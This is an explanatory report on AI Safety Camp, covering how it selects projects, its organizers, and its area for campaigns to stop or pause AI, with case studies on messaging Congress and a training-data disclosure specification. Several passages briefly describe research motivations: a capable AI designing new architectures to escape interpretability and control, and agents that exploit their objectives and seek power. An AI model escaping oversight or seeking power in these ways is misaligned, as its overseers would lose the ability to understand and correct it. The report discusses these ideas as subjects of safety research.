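# AI Safety Camp's Openness to Unconventional Research and to Advocacy for Pausing AI

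## What AI Safety Camp is and what counts as outside the mainstream

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online program in which small teams of volunteers work for about three months on projects meant to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most projects are research, such as how to test a model for dangerous behavior or keep it under human control, but some are campaigns. The camp has run since 2018 on small budgets, and many of its participants are new to the field. It accepts projects that more selective programs tend to pass over. These include arguments that nobody will ever be able to control sufficiently advanced AI and, since the 2024 edition, a separate group of projects aimed at stopping or pausing AI development.

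### How an edition runs

Each participant in AI Safety Camp joins a specific project. The project lead first sends the organizers a proposal. If they accept it, they help the lead turn it into a plan and publish it alongside the others. Anyone may then apply to the projects they like, and the lead reads the applications and picks the team. In its call for leads for the 11th edition, the camp asked only for a project idea and "some research experience".

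According to the homepage for AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, the organizers posted the accepted proposals on November 1, 2025, and leads had until December 21 to choose their teams. Teams worked from January 12 to April 19, 2026. There were 27 public projects, and each member was expected to work ten hours a week, including a weekly meeting, for a total of about 140 hours, or three and a half ordinary working weeks.

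The camp began in 2018 (the *AI Safety Camp* page on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field publishes, dates Remmelt Ellen's post about the first camp to June 7 of that year). In the first five editions, the organizers admitted people first, and everybody then brainstormed ideas together and sorted themselves into teams. Linda Linsefors, who helped run the first camp and several later ones, writes in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* that this sometimes produced teams whose members only superficially wanted the same thing, and that "it was kind of a mess". Since the 8th edition, in 2023, each team has formed around an existing idea. The organizers called the person in charge a "research lead" until the 10th edition. AI Safety Camp explained in 2023 that the lead chooses the new direction when a plan goes wrong.

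Linsefors thinks the change has a downside, because most participants no longer help invent the projects, but judges it worthwhile overall. Letting the leads select their teams took a huge task off the organizers and let the camp grow. The 9th edition, in 2024, had 159 participants and two staff, the most participants and the fewest staff of any edition up to then, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

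The format also affects which projects get in. In a mentored program, newcomers mostly work under an established researcher, who has to find the topic worth the time. The camp has relied on mentors only in its 6th edition. Linsefors grants that an experienced guide speeds things up but denies that newcomers need one, since if they did, the field could never have started. The project lead is not always the most senior person on the team. A proposal with an odd premise therefore needs approval from the organizers, who turn some proposals down, and a few applicants, but not a sponsor from a well-known laboratory.

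### Who gets in, and what it costs

For the 10th edition, in 2025, project leads took 192 of 420 applicants, or 46%, by Linsefors's figures. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, a directory of routes into the field, passes on much lower estimates for other programs: 3 to 10% at the selective full-time ones and closer to 20% at the part-time remote ones. The years differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large and the organizers intend it. Linsefors is proud of the rate and rejects the idea of turning people away to raise the camp's prestige. (This is the rate for people applying to teams. How many project proposals the organizers accept is a separate matter, and it is the one that decides what ideas the camp hosts.)

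The difference in money is larger still. MATS, which Larkin calls the largest and best-known technical program, is a 12-week full-time course in Berkeley and London. It offers a stipend of $1,250 a week and $2,000 a week for computing, or $39,000 over the 12 weeks, not counting housing. AI Safety Camp told donors when raising funds for its 11th edition that $40,000 would pay for an entire edition of 25 projects. It put the price of an edition with stipends for team members at $300,000. Even the organizers worked as volunteers in the 2024 edition, having frozen their own salaries, as AI Safety Camp told applicants.

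A project costs about $1,600, so one that comes to nothing mostly wastes its members' spare time. The low cost makes unconventional projects easier to afford, but it doesn't limit the harm a project could do.

AI Safety Camp has described itself as "part incubator and part talent funnel", meaning it tries to start new initiatives and bring people into the field. Linsefors ranks learning by doing as the camp's main benefit and meeting collaborators as the second. The projects' direct results come third, because three months of part-time work is not a lot, particularly when team members start as strangers. If that ranking is right, a project can be worthwhile for its members even when its central idea turns out to be mistaken. A funder who is paying for results has more reason to worry about mistaken ideas. Linsefors still wants every project to aim at a real effect on the world, partly because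 people learn more that way.

### The organizers

Linsefors co-organized the 1st, 8th, 9th and 10th editions but, restless with repeating the same program and wanting to do other things, announced in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* that someone else would have to organize any 11th. Ellen has co-organized every edition but the 2nd. Robert Kralisch joined for the 10th.

Since the 11th edition, Ellen has coordinated the projects to stop or pause AI, and Kralisch has coordinated the conceptual and technical research. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, Ellen invites proposals for such projects and urges workers, consumer groups, environmentalists and others to ally against the pursuit of powerful AI. Ellen also led a project in the 11th edition, a writers' circle for critiques of how AI firms skip over safety failures.

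Because of the split, people with different interests are responsible for the two halves of the program, so one organizer's statement about the camp's purpose may not hold for the other half. Linsefors similarly cautions that the theory of change is a personal view and that other organizers might disagree about what is central.

### Two ways to be outside the mainstream

The homepage for the camp's 11th edition describes a range of views on how hard AI safety is. At one end is the view that aligning an AI with a human (getting it to pursue what that person wants) does not look too difficult, so the remaining work is to align it with everybody and prevent misuse. At the other is the view that "aligning fully autonomous AI to stay safe is literally impossible", so nobody should build it. The organizers say their projects cover this range, and that each has a plausible theory of change (a chain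 of steps by which it should make the world safer) under some reasonable set of assumptions. They do not ask that these assumptions agree with one another, and they tell applicants to decide for themselves which projects to believe in.

Many of AI Safety Camp's projects would fit in any safety program. Those announced for its 11th edition include Adrians Skapars's study of when "probes" (simple classifiers that monitor a model for worrying behavior) fail, and Ihor Kendiukhov's extension of published experiments in which a trusted AI model helps control an untrusted one. In the December 2026 survey *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg treats the camp's projects, along with those of MATS and two other programs, as bets on how to train the next researchers. The camp also takes on some projects that other programs would not.

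Those bets are of two kinds, which are easily confused. One is unconventional research, meaning work that rests on assumptions or methods that most funded AI safety groups did not share when the camp accepted it. Matt Farr's project on "substrate-flexible risk" is an example. Researchers who try to understand AI systems by looking inside them develop their tools on the kinds of system that exist now. Farr worries that a capable AI could propose new architectures on which those tools work badly or not at all, and so escape the methods meant to interpret and control it. The project aimed to formalize this argument and sketch a way to test it. Farr says that it challenges assumptions which "nobody seems to be questioning enough". Farr has a reason to promote the project, and a Tokyo safety conference had already accepted an earlier version of the paper, so the idea was not being ignored. Still,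 other researchers can examine the claim and find it right or wrong.

The other kind is advocacy, which aims to change what the public, companies or governments do rather than mainly to find something out. Also in the 11th edition, a lead named Yakko sought organizers for Stop AI, a group that demands a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The recruits were to educate their local communities and mobilize them for nonviolent resistance. The worth of such a project depends on whether people turn out and whether that makes a ban more likely, so a reviewer can't check it the way one checks a proof or an experiment.

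The two kinds of project are open to different objections. Critics could object that Farr's argument is wrong or too vague to test, in which case the main loss is some months of effort. An advocacy project can do damage even if its claims about the danger of superintelligence are correct. Ananthi Al Ramiah, who led a project on public mobilization in the same edition, cites critics such as Anton Leicht, who warn that a mass movement for AI safety could seem manufactured, come under the influence of rich funders or politicians, or make incoherent demands.

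The line between research and advocacy is blurry in practice. Stop AI's case for a ban includes a research claim that it is theoretically impossible to control superintelligence well enough to keep it safe. If that claim is wrong, the case for a permanent ban is weaker, though the case for a temporary pause might still hold. Will Petillo's project used a standard modeling method to map how the world might reach a treaty pausing AI development. Its intended users included PauseAI, a separate group that seeks an international pause, so the method was research but the purpose was at least partly advocacy. A project's purpose is a better basis for classifying it than its members' day-to-day work.

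### The mainstream moves

Whether a project counts as outside the mainstream also depends on the year. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew a great deal of attention, but only a minority of AI safety funders supported a pause. The camp opened its stop/pause area for the next edition, which took applications until December 1, 2023 and started in January 2024. Ellen counted about five stop/pause projects in 2024 and again in 2025, compared with about five times as many others. Even so, AI Safety Camp (2025) listed "Stop/Pause AI" first among the results of the 10th edition. During a fundraiser that year, one potential donor gave Ellen's stop/pause agenda as the specific reason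 for hesitating.

By autumn 2026, the demand for a pause had reached a much wider public. On October 13, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter for general readers from the Center for AI Safety, reported the launch of Team Human, which it describes as a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow down AI. An established safety organization was now presenting such a demand as one of the month's main events. The matter is still not settled, as the same issue led with an accord that six American AI companies had signed at the White House on September 29, which contains only voluntary commitments to safety practices. Some positions have also moved further toward the mainstream than others. An agreement to slow down is close to what PauseAI wants, but well short of the permanent ban that Stop AI wants. Readers judging the camp's 2023 decision should therefore consider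 how a pause project looked then, and those judging the 12th edition should not assume that the same project is still a daring choice.

Applications to join the camp's next teams run from November 13 to 29, according to Larkin's November 4, 2026 update of the directory. Larkin does not number the edition, but the dates fit the 12th. If the organizers keep to the previous year's calendar, leads will choose their teams in December and work will begin in January 2027. The money came from an appeal, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, in which Ellen asked donors for $90,000, with a minimum of $20,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered to match their donations.

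In the same appeal, AI Safety Camp announced two changes of direction. The organizers were looking into incubating projects in areas they consider crucial and neglected, "particularly for slowing down AI development", which would give advocacy more room. They also intended to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously before accepting them. This could make it harder for research that starts from unusual assumptions to be accepted, depending on whether the organizers ask for better arguments or more familiar ones.

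## How a project proposal gets accepted

AI Safety Camp's organizers choose each edition's projects over a few weeks in autumn. For the 11th edition, proposals were due by September 28, 2025, and the organizers planned to publish the accepted ones on October 25. They set aside most of the time in between to help applicants improve their proposals, and judged only the improved versions.

### From draft to team

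The process begins with an open call. For the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp invited projects on stopping or pausing AI development, aligning AI, "deconfusion" (clearing up the field's basic concepts), or anything else the applicant thought would make the world safer from AI. The idea didn't have to be original, as long as applicants understood it and credited its source. Each applicant could submit two proposals but lead only one project.

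Applicants write their first draft in a template. Besides a summary of 50 to 200 words, AI Safety Camp suggests covering the theory of change, the assumptions about AI and society it depends on, the first step, a backup plan, and the most and least ambitious versions of the project. A separate section covers ways the project could make the world worse. The draft may be unfinished, but it should address the people who might join the team, because the final version goes on the camp's website.

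Anyone who applies on time to lead a project gets at least one call with an organizer. Linsefors writes in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* that the organizers talk even to the applicants they reject. The organizer whose ideas best match the proposal then works on it with the applicant, mostly by commenting on the document. Former project leads and a few other trusted people comment too. For the 11th edition, applicants had until October 19 to revise their proposals.

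Giving individual feedback on proposals takes a lot of work. When announcing its 10th edition, AI Safety Camp called this feedback "the biggest bottleneck in our system" and asked for volunteers to help. The feedback probably makes the camp more open, since someone sympathetic helps improve a clumsy first draft of a strange idea before anyone judges it. But an organizer who has spent three weeks improving a proposal is less detached when judging it.

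The organizers then publish all the accepted proposals together, and anyone may apply to join. For the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp published them on November 1, a week later than planned, and moved the application deadline from November 16 to November 23. The organizers do show a preference in the order of the list. Linsefors, who thinks AI development has to slow down, suggested putting the stop/pause projects first on the website to draw more attention to them.

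Finally, the leads interview candidates and choose their teams. They have a lot of freedom in this, and Linsefors says the organizers would never ask a lead to take somebody the lead doesn't want. Jonathan Kallay's project in the 11th edition was meant to give consumers more leverage over AI companies. Because it aimed to serve the values of most people, Kallay said it was "not open to rationalists, transhumanists, etc." Rationalists are the community around LessWrong, and much of the AI safety field has come from that community. Manuela García Toro welcomed entry-level researchers to a project on the emotional risks of chatbots.

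The 10th edition had 32 projects, and their leads picked 192 people, an average of six per project. The camp's template gives a normal team size of three to five, including the lead. AI Safety Camp reported 405 applications in its fundraiser for the 11th edition, while Linsefors's essay gives 420. Neither source explains the gap, which could come from a few late applications or a count made on another day. The acceptance rate for applicants was 47% using the lower total and 46% using the higher one. Neither source gives the share of project proposals that the organizers turned down.

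### The four criteria

AI Safety Camp listed the same four criteria for project proposals, in nearly the same words, in its calls for the 9th, 10th and 11th editions: the theory of change, the plan and its fit with the camp's format, the downside risk, and the project lead.

For the theory of change, applicants explain how their project would make the world safer if it succeeded. One team in the 11th edition wrote theirs as a chain of arrows. It wanted to build tools to let social scientists and other experts test AI models without an engineer's help. Wider access would bring in more experts, who would make the tests more mature, and better tests would lead to better safety decisions, which would lower the risk. Each arrow is an assumption that could fail. But the organizers ask what would happen if the project succeeded, so a proposal doesn't lose points in this part for being unlikely to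 succeed.

The plan has to suit a remote team working for three months. For very ambitious projects, the organizers recommend choosing a smaller goal for the camp. They are less strict about how settled the plan must be. Linsefors has warned against letting the team decide what to do, but some leads have let the team decide anyway. Kallay's summary, for instance, has an initial plan but leaves the participants to negotiate the actual one. Linsefors would be interested in seeing more projects like this, but with higher requirements for the lead, because they are harder to run.

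Downside risk means harm to the world. A project that merely fails has no downside risk in this sense. The most common danger, according to the calls, is that a safety project speeds up AI capabilities, and the organizers reject any proposal that they expect to help capabilities more than safety. The template also mentions "infohazards", meaning information that is dangerous to spread. Linsefors told donors that harm is the point on which the organizers are strictest. (In an earlier discussion, Linsefors had named the theory of change as the only thing worth filtering hard for. Perhaps the emphasis shifted, or perhaps Linsefors simply considers both essential.)

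The organizers want to know whether the lead has the skills, commitment and time for the project, because they will advertise it and recruit for it, and they don't want the lead to let the team down. The lead doesn't need much of a reputation. Tristan Williams, who led a project in an earlier edition, commented on the fundraiser that SPAR, another research program, would probably have wanted a more experienced lead. Williams thinks the camp took the project because it considered the idea and not just the applicant's experience.

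The organizers do not require a proposal to be more important than others, or to rest on premises that are true or even likely.

### What changed between editions

AI Safety Camp kept its criteria the same but changed the conditions for applying. It required the least of project leads in the 9th edition and doubled the minimum hours for the 10th. The biggest change in who could lead a project came with the 11th.

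| | 9th edition (2024) | 10th edition (2025) | 11th edition (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience required of leads | Research | Research | Research, or, for stop/pause projects, work in the same area |
| Proposals per applicant | No limit | No limit | Two |
| Projects one person could lead | Two | One | One |
| Lead's minimum hours per week | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Stipend for leads | $1,500 | $1,500 | None when the call went out |

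In the 9th and 10th editions, all project leads needed research experience, including those who wanted to run campaigns. Someone who had spent years organizing workers might not have qualified. For the 11th edition, the organizers kept this rule only for research projects. A year of a PhD, a completed AI safety research program or an internship at a safety organization qualifies a lead outright, and other research experience can count. Leads of stop/pause projects instead had to have overseen work in the area of their project. In the call's example, the lead of a project to organize tech workers for collective bargaining would need experience of doing that.

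On paper, the new rule is more demanding. A research lead can come from any discipline, but an advocacy lead must either have supervised the same kind of work before or send "a solid plan to recruit and rely on teammates who have". The team does not exist yet when the lead applies, so the organizers have to take the recruiting plan partly on trust.

The camp also changed how it described the advocacy projects. In the 9th edition they had their own area, called "To not build uncontrollable AI", and the call tied it to reasons why people could not control AGI (AI that can do most of what humans can) well enough, or soon enough, to keep it safe. The calls for the 10th and 11th editions dropped this premise. They described the camp's purpose as ensuring that future AIs are "either reasonably safe or not built at all" and listed stopping or pausing AI among the welcome kinds of project. A lead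 who thinks control is possible but wants more time for it fits comfortably under that description. (Such a lead could have argued for a place in the 2024 area too, thanks to the words about time.)

### Why so much gets through

Three features of the procedure make it easier for unusual projects to get in than the criteria alone would suggest.

Proposals to AI Safety Camp don't compete with each other. Linsefors told donors that the camp accepts every project that meets a minimum standard. An unconventional proposal therefore only has to be good enough, not better than a familiar one. When proposals compete for a fixed number of places, judges will often choose a safe one that nobody dislikes over a risky one that divides them.

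This works as long as there is room for everyone who qualifies, and there mostly has been. The camp accepted 14 projects for the 8th edition and, judging by its growth figures, about 27 for the 9th and 32 for the 10th. But organizers' time limits how many projects the camp can take. Before the 11th edition, AI Safety Camp told donors that two organizers could commit to only 25 projects, and that a third would allow 35. The 11th had 27 public projects. If many more good proposals arrive than the organizers can handle, they'll have to either give each less attention or rank them, which would make proposals compete for places again.

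A proposal needs to persuade only one organizer. Linsefors has explained that any organizer can accept a project without the others' consent, and that all of them then support it, even if they don't like it. The organizers agreed to this because they value the diversity that results.

How much this matters depends on how far the organizers disagree. Linsefors and Ellen both support slowing AI down, but Linsefors, unlike Ellen, also thinks technical alignment work is worthwhile. By Linsefors's account in early 2025, Ellen had not accepted any project that Linsefors would have rejected, so the organizers' independence may have mattered less until then than one would expect. It could matter more now that Linsefors, who favored both kinds of work, has stopped organizing. That left Ellen, who already oversaw the stop/pause projects, and Kralisch, who coordinates the technical and conceptual research.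 Each applicant deals mainly with the organizer responsible for that kind of project, who is likely to be the most sympathetic to it.

Most importantly, the organizers judge each theory of change under the proposal's own assumptions, which must be plausible but which the organizers need not share. AI Safety Camp told donors that it may even accept a proposal the organizers don't yet consider a priority, if the lead uses their feedback and guides the team well. Judging proposals this way let the 11th edition include both Yakko's project for Stop AI, which holds that nobody can keep superintelligence under control, and a project by Jobst Heitzig, whose team was designing agents meant to stay safe at any level of capability. Acceptance therefore depends a good deal on what each organizer considers plausible.

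### Two proposals put to the test

The organizers accepted both Heitzig's project and one by Dr Waku, who makes long videos about AI safety and proposed a YouTube channel of short ones on the risk of losing control of AI. The organizers' deliberations are private, but the criteria and AI Safety Camp's summaries of the projects are public, so anyone can check the two projects against the criteria.

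Dr Waku's stated goals for the channel were 1,000 subscribers, advertising income and a sustainable way of running it. None of these makes the world safer by itself. For that, viewers would have to start taking the risk seriously, and a more worried public would have to change what companies or governments do. Both are plausible, so the theory of change passes the criterion, which doesn't require evidence that short videos change anybody's mind.

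Heitzig's theory of change is more intricate. Most designs for AI agents have the agent maximize some measure of how good the outcome is. Heitzig considers this inherently unsafe because a capable enough agent would exploit any gap between the measure and what people really want, and would seek power for itself, since power is useful for almost any goal. The proposed agents would instead "softly" maximize (increase without going to extremes) a measure of humanity's total long-term power. They would estimate this from a model of their surroundings and human behavior, allowing for a very wide range of possible human goals. An agent that took power away from people would then score badly by its own measure.

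A skeptic could answer that a capable agent could exploit a measure of human power like any other. Soft maximizing is presumably meant to limit this, and whether it does so enough is left to the research. In October, the organizers only have to find it plausible that the design could be safer than the usual one.

Dr Waku's proposal has a very good plan. It divides the work into choosing topics, writing scripts, making thumbnails, presenting and posting, with a paid outside editor, and every member contributes at least one script. A remote team can do this in three months. Heitzig promised only a contribution to one aspect of a safe design for AGI, the kind of smaller goal the organizers recommend, because nobody could finish the whole design in that time.

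The two projects differ most in their downside risk. A video channel is unlikely to speed up AI capabilities, so the camp's firmest rule hardly applies to it. It could still do harm, because people running a channel that depends on views have a reason to exaggerate, and sensational videos might make the whole subject look silly. The organizers can take that into account, but they have no rule for it as definite as the one on capabilities. Heitzig's team planned to write software for agents that act partly on their own in many environments, which could clearly make AI more capable. The organizers have to weigh this against the gain in safety, and how large that gain looks depends on whether they believe the theory of change. Someone who thought the power measure hopeless would see only a way to build better agents. Even the strictest criterion therefore depends partly on assumptions that the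 organizers have agreed to take as given.

The leads' qualifications are easy to assess. Dr Waku already had experience with videos on the subject, and Heitzig had led SatisfAI, a 9th edition project that Linsefors lists among that edition's good results.

Small changes to either proposal would have given the organizers grounds to reject it. They could have rejected Dr Waku's if the lead had never made a video and had no plan to recruit someone who had. They could have rejected Heitzig's if it had promised a finished agent by April, or if it had dropped the measure of human power and kept the rest. The criteria don't allow them to reject a project because its premise, though plausible, is probably wrong, or because the same volunteers would do more good elsewhere.

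### Can newcomers judge for themselves?

Linsefors has described the reasoning behind this as a "let's try everything" approach. After working on many ideas in AI safety and changing views several times, Linsefors is very uncertain which direction is right and suspects that the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet. If so, an organizer who accepts only the projects that seem most promising may reject the one that would lead to it.

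Volunteers might still waste their time on bad projects. Linsefors responds that participants are adults. The organizers try to tell them honestly what to expect, require each lead to publish a plan detailed enough to judge, and let people decide what is worth their time. Linsefors recalls one participant who regretted joining and felt they would have learned more doing other things, but says that alumni regularly report how useful the camp was.

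Chris Leong, who took part in the 2020 edition and later led a project on AI advisors that would help people act wisely, thinks this is "expecting a bit too much" of people who are new to the field. Leong, who praised the camp and gave it money in the same discussion, is mainly concerned with what participants learn. Leong argued that if the organizers insisted that every project have a strong theory of impact (another name for a theory of change), participants would develop their own sense of how to think about impact, which makes researchers much more valuable.

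Linsefors replied that the organizers already require a theory of impact that makes sense, and that this is one of their main criteria. That is true, but it doesn't quite answer Leong's objection. Leong wanted a stricter requirement, and a theory can make sense without being strong.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Linsefors gave a better argument for keeping the bar low. More people want to work on AI safety than there are places for them, so many people on a mediocre project would otherwise be studying alone, and Linsefors thinks they still learn more from the project. The 10th edition gives this some support, because its leads turned away more than half of the applicants, so closing the weaker projects would not have guaranteed their members a place on better ones. But the argument doesn't address Leong's additional concern about what people learn. A newcomer who spends three months on a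 project with a weak theory of change might come away with more skill and worse judgment. Surveying members of strong and weak projects some time later would help to settle this.

### A stricter test for the 12th edition

In its appeal for the 12th edition, AI Safety Camp said it planned to examine research assumptions more rigorously so that participants would develop "stronger research intuitions" as well as learning by doing. Leong had reasoned similarly a year earlier, although the appeal doesn't mention Leong. The plan can't have been a response to the 11th edition's results, because the appeal was already online in January 2026, when that edition's teams had only just started work.

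Applicants could already list their assumptions in the template. A more rigorous evaluation would presumably include checking whether those assumptions are sound. For example, organizers could ask leads to give the best evidence against their own premise and say what would make them abandon it. An unusual project could still be accepted under that test. It would have less chance if an organizer simply rejected premises that seemed unlikely, because the camp would then no longer be judging proposals under their own assumptions.

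Either version would take more of the organizers' time, which was already the bottleneck. AI Safety Camp would hire another organizer only if its appeal reached the higher funding tier, between $126,000 and $180,000. With the same small team, closer scrutiny could mean fewer projects or less help with each draft.

The organizers also said they would look more closely only at research assumptions, not at those behind advocacy projects, such as the idea that a bigger movement would make a pause more likely.

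## Projects to stop or pause AI development

In its 9th edition, in 2024, AI Safety Camp created a separate area for projects against AI development, which Ellen called "Do Not Build Uncontrollable AI". In its list for applicants, AI Safety Camp described the area's purpose as restricting corporations "from recklessly scaling the training and uses of ML models" (ML is machine learning, the technique behind current AI). The organizers believed that no other program had such an area. They hoped to expand from four projects to 15 in the next edition if they had enough money, but they announced five.

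The area existed shortly before it got its current name. In a discussion with donors, AI Safety Camp quoted a grant evaluator who was "not super interested" in it, and explained that the organizers called it the "AI non-safety" stream at the time. The evaluation was apparently of the 8th edition, in 2023, so Ellen had probably been gathering these projects for a year before the camp advertised them as a group.

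### Two organizers, two reasons

To Ellen, making a system safe means limiting the harm it can do, and that harm comes from how the system interacts with the world around it. A model can therefore pass every laboratory test and still do damage once a company sells it for an untested purpose. Ellen concludes that safety work has to cover the whole context of use, including the product's users, society and the natural environment. Ellen also argues that if a company can't design an AI product that doesn't hurt its current users, nobody has sound grounds for believing that a much bigger version will be safe for future generations.

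Ellen also argues from speed. Companies put models into use and connect them to more and more outside systems, while safety researchers chase after them, looking for ways to contain models that are already on the market. Ellen calls this "a losing game". The research may even help the companies, which can use it to make a dangerous product look safe, a practice known as safety-washing. (Ellen believes as well that nobody could ever keep fully autonomous AI safe, but neither argument needs that premise.)

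The argument from small harms is the weaker of the two. A company may tolerate a chatbot that gives bad advice because the advice does the company little harm, and still be careful with a system that could kill its own employees. The argument from speed requires only that safety methods are falling behind, and someone could accept that while expecting them to catch up eventually.

Linsefors supports the area for a different reason. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors, 2024) appealed for money, and a commenter questioned Ellen's judgment of research. Linsefors replied that alignment is "probably technically possible", but that researchers would still need more time to solve it. Projects that stop or slow AI provide that time, so Linsefors was happy to have them as long as their side effects were not too bad. Linsefors was still trying to understand exactly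 why Ellen thinks alignment is impossible, but didn't consider the answer very important for the camp.

Linsefors's reason supports pausing AI until researchers know how to align it, but gives much less support to a permanent ban. Ellen's view supports both, but Ellen did not make it a condition of entry. In the same discussion, Ellen wanted the area open to anyone who thought that researchers were not on track to control AGI, that control has fundamental limits, or that corporations were doing increasing harm in how they scale up AI. The last criterion would admit an illustrator who is angry about copyright and has no opinion on superintelligence. Ellen sometimes uses Linsefors's argument too, and wrote to a hesitant donor in AI Safety Camp's 2025 fundraiser that slowing AI down gives alignment researchers more time to work out the problem.

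At least at the start, the organizers did not hold proposals in this area to a lower standard. For the 9th edition, they rejected a third of them and a fifth of the others. They accepted four proposals in this area and rejected only about two, so the difference in rates may be due to chance.

The project lists for the 9th, 10th and 11th editions all begin with projects to stop or pause AI development. Linsefors, the organizer who thinks alignment can probably be solved, favored this order.

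### Counting the projects

Published figures for the number of stop/pause projects disagree, mostly because the organizers have drawn the boundary in different places.

| Edition | Listed as stop/pause | Other counts | All projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th (2024) | 4 | About 5 (Ellen, in 2025) | 29 announced, 26 started |
| 10th (2025) | 5, two of them without a lead | 3 with published results | 32 |
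| 11th (2026) | 5 in the announcement, 4 on the homepage | 10 (fundraising page) | 27 on the homepage |

For the 9th edition, the applicants' list settles the matter at four. Ellen's "about five" was a round figure covering two years at once. For the 10th, AI Safety Camp announced exactly five, but two could go ahead only if somebody volunteered to lead them. When AI Safety Camp published the edition's results, three projects appeared under the stop/pause heading. (Ellen's own project that year, an attempt to formalize an argument that AGI cannot be contained, was listed under evaluating risks and is not in the count.)

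The number of such projects in the 11th edition is harder to determine. AI Safety Camp's announcement began with five, but AI Safety Camp told donors that Ellen was "seeing the number double to 10". Both figures can be right, since the higher one probably covers two groups of five on the edition's homepage, one under "Let's not build what we can't control" and the other under a heading about helping stakeholders make wiser decisions on AI. Some projects in the second group don't fit well under stopping or pausing AI. Kallay's project on consumer pressure, for instance, was explicitly a search for an alternative to protesting for bans.

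Whether the area has grown depends on which homepage groups are counted. With only the first group, it had four of 27 projects in 2026, or 15%, compared with 14% of those announced in 2024. With both groups, it had a third of the 2026 program.

The homepage lists only four projects in the first group because it omits Yakko's, which was to recruit local organizers for Stop AI. The organizers had accepted it, since they included it among the projects that "will run", but they gave no reason for its absence. Yakko may have withdrawn it, or it may have continued without a public listing. An unlisted project would fit the totals, since Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 research proposals, which together with Ellen's ten makes 29, two more than the 27 "public projects". There is no sign that the Stop AI project took place as part of the camp.

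AI Safety Camp let donors earmark gifts of $5,000 or more for a particular kind of work, and two donors gave a total of $15,000 for stop/pause projects.

### Writing to legislators

The teams of the 9th and 10th editions reported what they wrote and whom they reached. None appears to have measured whether its work changed public opinion or the actions of governments and companies.

Williams's project in the 9th edition, *Assessing the Potential of Congressional Messaging Campaigns for AIS* (AIS is AI safety), came closest to studying the question. The plan combined policy research with advocacy. The team would first find out whether having voters contact the US Congress works, then develop the best strategy for doing so about AI, and finally, if time allowed, run a campaign.

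*Talking to Congress* (Williams, 2024) reported the first results on March 9, 2024, less than two months after the teams started. The team had spent about 50 hours on research, held ten discussions with current and former congressional staff, and talked to many organizations working on AI policy. Most of these organizations were neutral or positive about encouraging voters to write to Congress, but it was not a priority for any part of the AI safety field.

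The best evidence the team found came from two experiments on state legislators. Researchers randomly chose which legislators would receive messages from voters, so any later difference in voting was probably due to the messages. The messages raised support for the requested position by 12% in Michigan and by 20% in New Hampshire. The team found no experiment of that quality on Congress, so it relied on surveys of congressional staff. In one, 70% of offices indicated that fewer than 50 personal messages could be enough to influence an undecided member. Williams describes this once as enough to make the member take the requested action and once as enough to make the office consider it, which is a much smaller effect. Staff also have a reason to exaggerate how closely they listen to voters, because listening is part of their job.

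As much as 90% of what legislators receive is template letters, which the team thought might even do harm, so it advised people to write their own. A good message makes one request, gives the bill number if there is one, and tells a personal story. It should go to the writer's own representative, preferably one who is still undecided, well before the vote. Campaigners should try to get everyone to write within the same week, because offices usually summarize their mail weekly and report only the biggest topics. In-person visits seem to work best. The evidence on social media conflicts. In one survey, 35% of staff said that fewer than ten posts would get their attention, while other staff said that nobody in their office tracked posts.

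Williams and the team also explained how a letter is supposed to make AI safer. Legislators care what their voters think but often misjudge it. A 1963 study by Miller and Stokes found a correlation of only 0.19 between districts' views on foreign affairs and what their representatives believed those views were, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but most legislators are not working on it. Letters would correct the misjudgment, and more legislators would then take up the issue. This would make regulation more likely, which would reduce the danger.

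The team supported the early steps with several studies but largely did not defend the last one, from regulation to safety, because they considered it too big a subject for the report. They acknowledged that whether regulation improves safety depends on the specific proposal. This step matters most for an area that exists to restrict AI companies, since Congress could respond to many letters with a law that doesn't restrict any company. The team was open about other weaknesses, and cited a 2015 dissertation by Abernathy that tested what makes messages more effective and found little that did.

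The project completed its first stage and much of its second. The team was planning a website where people could send their concerns about AI to their representatives, but there is no record of a campaign or of a legislator who changed position because of the project. One reader reported that the Australian Parliament might discuss an AI safety institute after about 15 emails and two meetings, which took about four hours in total. That reader had acted independently, and the team had already cited the case. The project's clearest results were among its participants. Williams told donors that two team members went on to focus on AI safety, and that at least one called the project a significant part of the reason.

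### Disclosing what models are trained on

Ellen led a project in the 9th edition called "Lawyers (and coders) for restricting AI data laundering". Pochinkov (2023) summarized the plan in *AISC 2024* as attacking AI companies through copyright. Companies train generative models on huge amounts of other people's writing and art. If a court forbade a company to use that material, it would have to stop training and selling its large models. Lawyers on the team would file takedown requests under American copyright law and prepare a lawsuit in the European Union, while coders would build a tool for artists to check whether a dataset contained their work.

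The part about disclosure got furthest. Marcel Mir joined the 9th edition just after finishing a law degree with a thesis on the transparency rules in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In a comment on the 2025 fundraiser, Mir recalled working on a simple technical way to meet the Act's requirement that companies be open about their training data. Mir didn't name the project, but no other project on the edition's list fits. Ellen counts a specification called *MILD* ("minimal item-level documentation") among the projects to slow down AI.

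Authors can't enforce their rights without knowing whether a company has copied their work. But a company that published its whole training set would be giving it to competitors and republishing other people's work. *MILD* proposes that the company instead publish a short record for each item in the set. The record would include a hash, which is a code computed from the contents of a file, and details of how the company got the item. Those details would be the author's name for licensed work, and the web address and date of retrieval for unlicensed work. Companies could leave out material they had made themselves.

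A photographer who suspected a company of using a picture would compute the hash of the original file and search for it in the company's records. A match would show that the company had copied the file. The absence of a match would prove much less, because changing a single pixel completely changes an ordinary hash. *MILD* therefore also includes a second type of code, such as the International Standard Content Code, designed to recognize content after small changes. Regulators could search the records in the same way for known images of child abuse, which had turned up in LAION-5B, a large public collection of training images.

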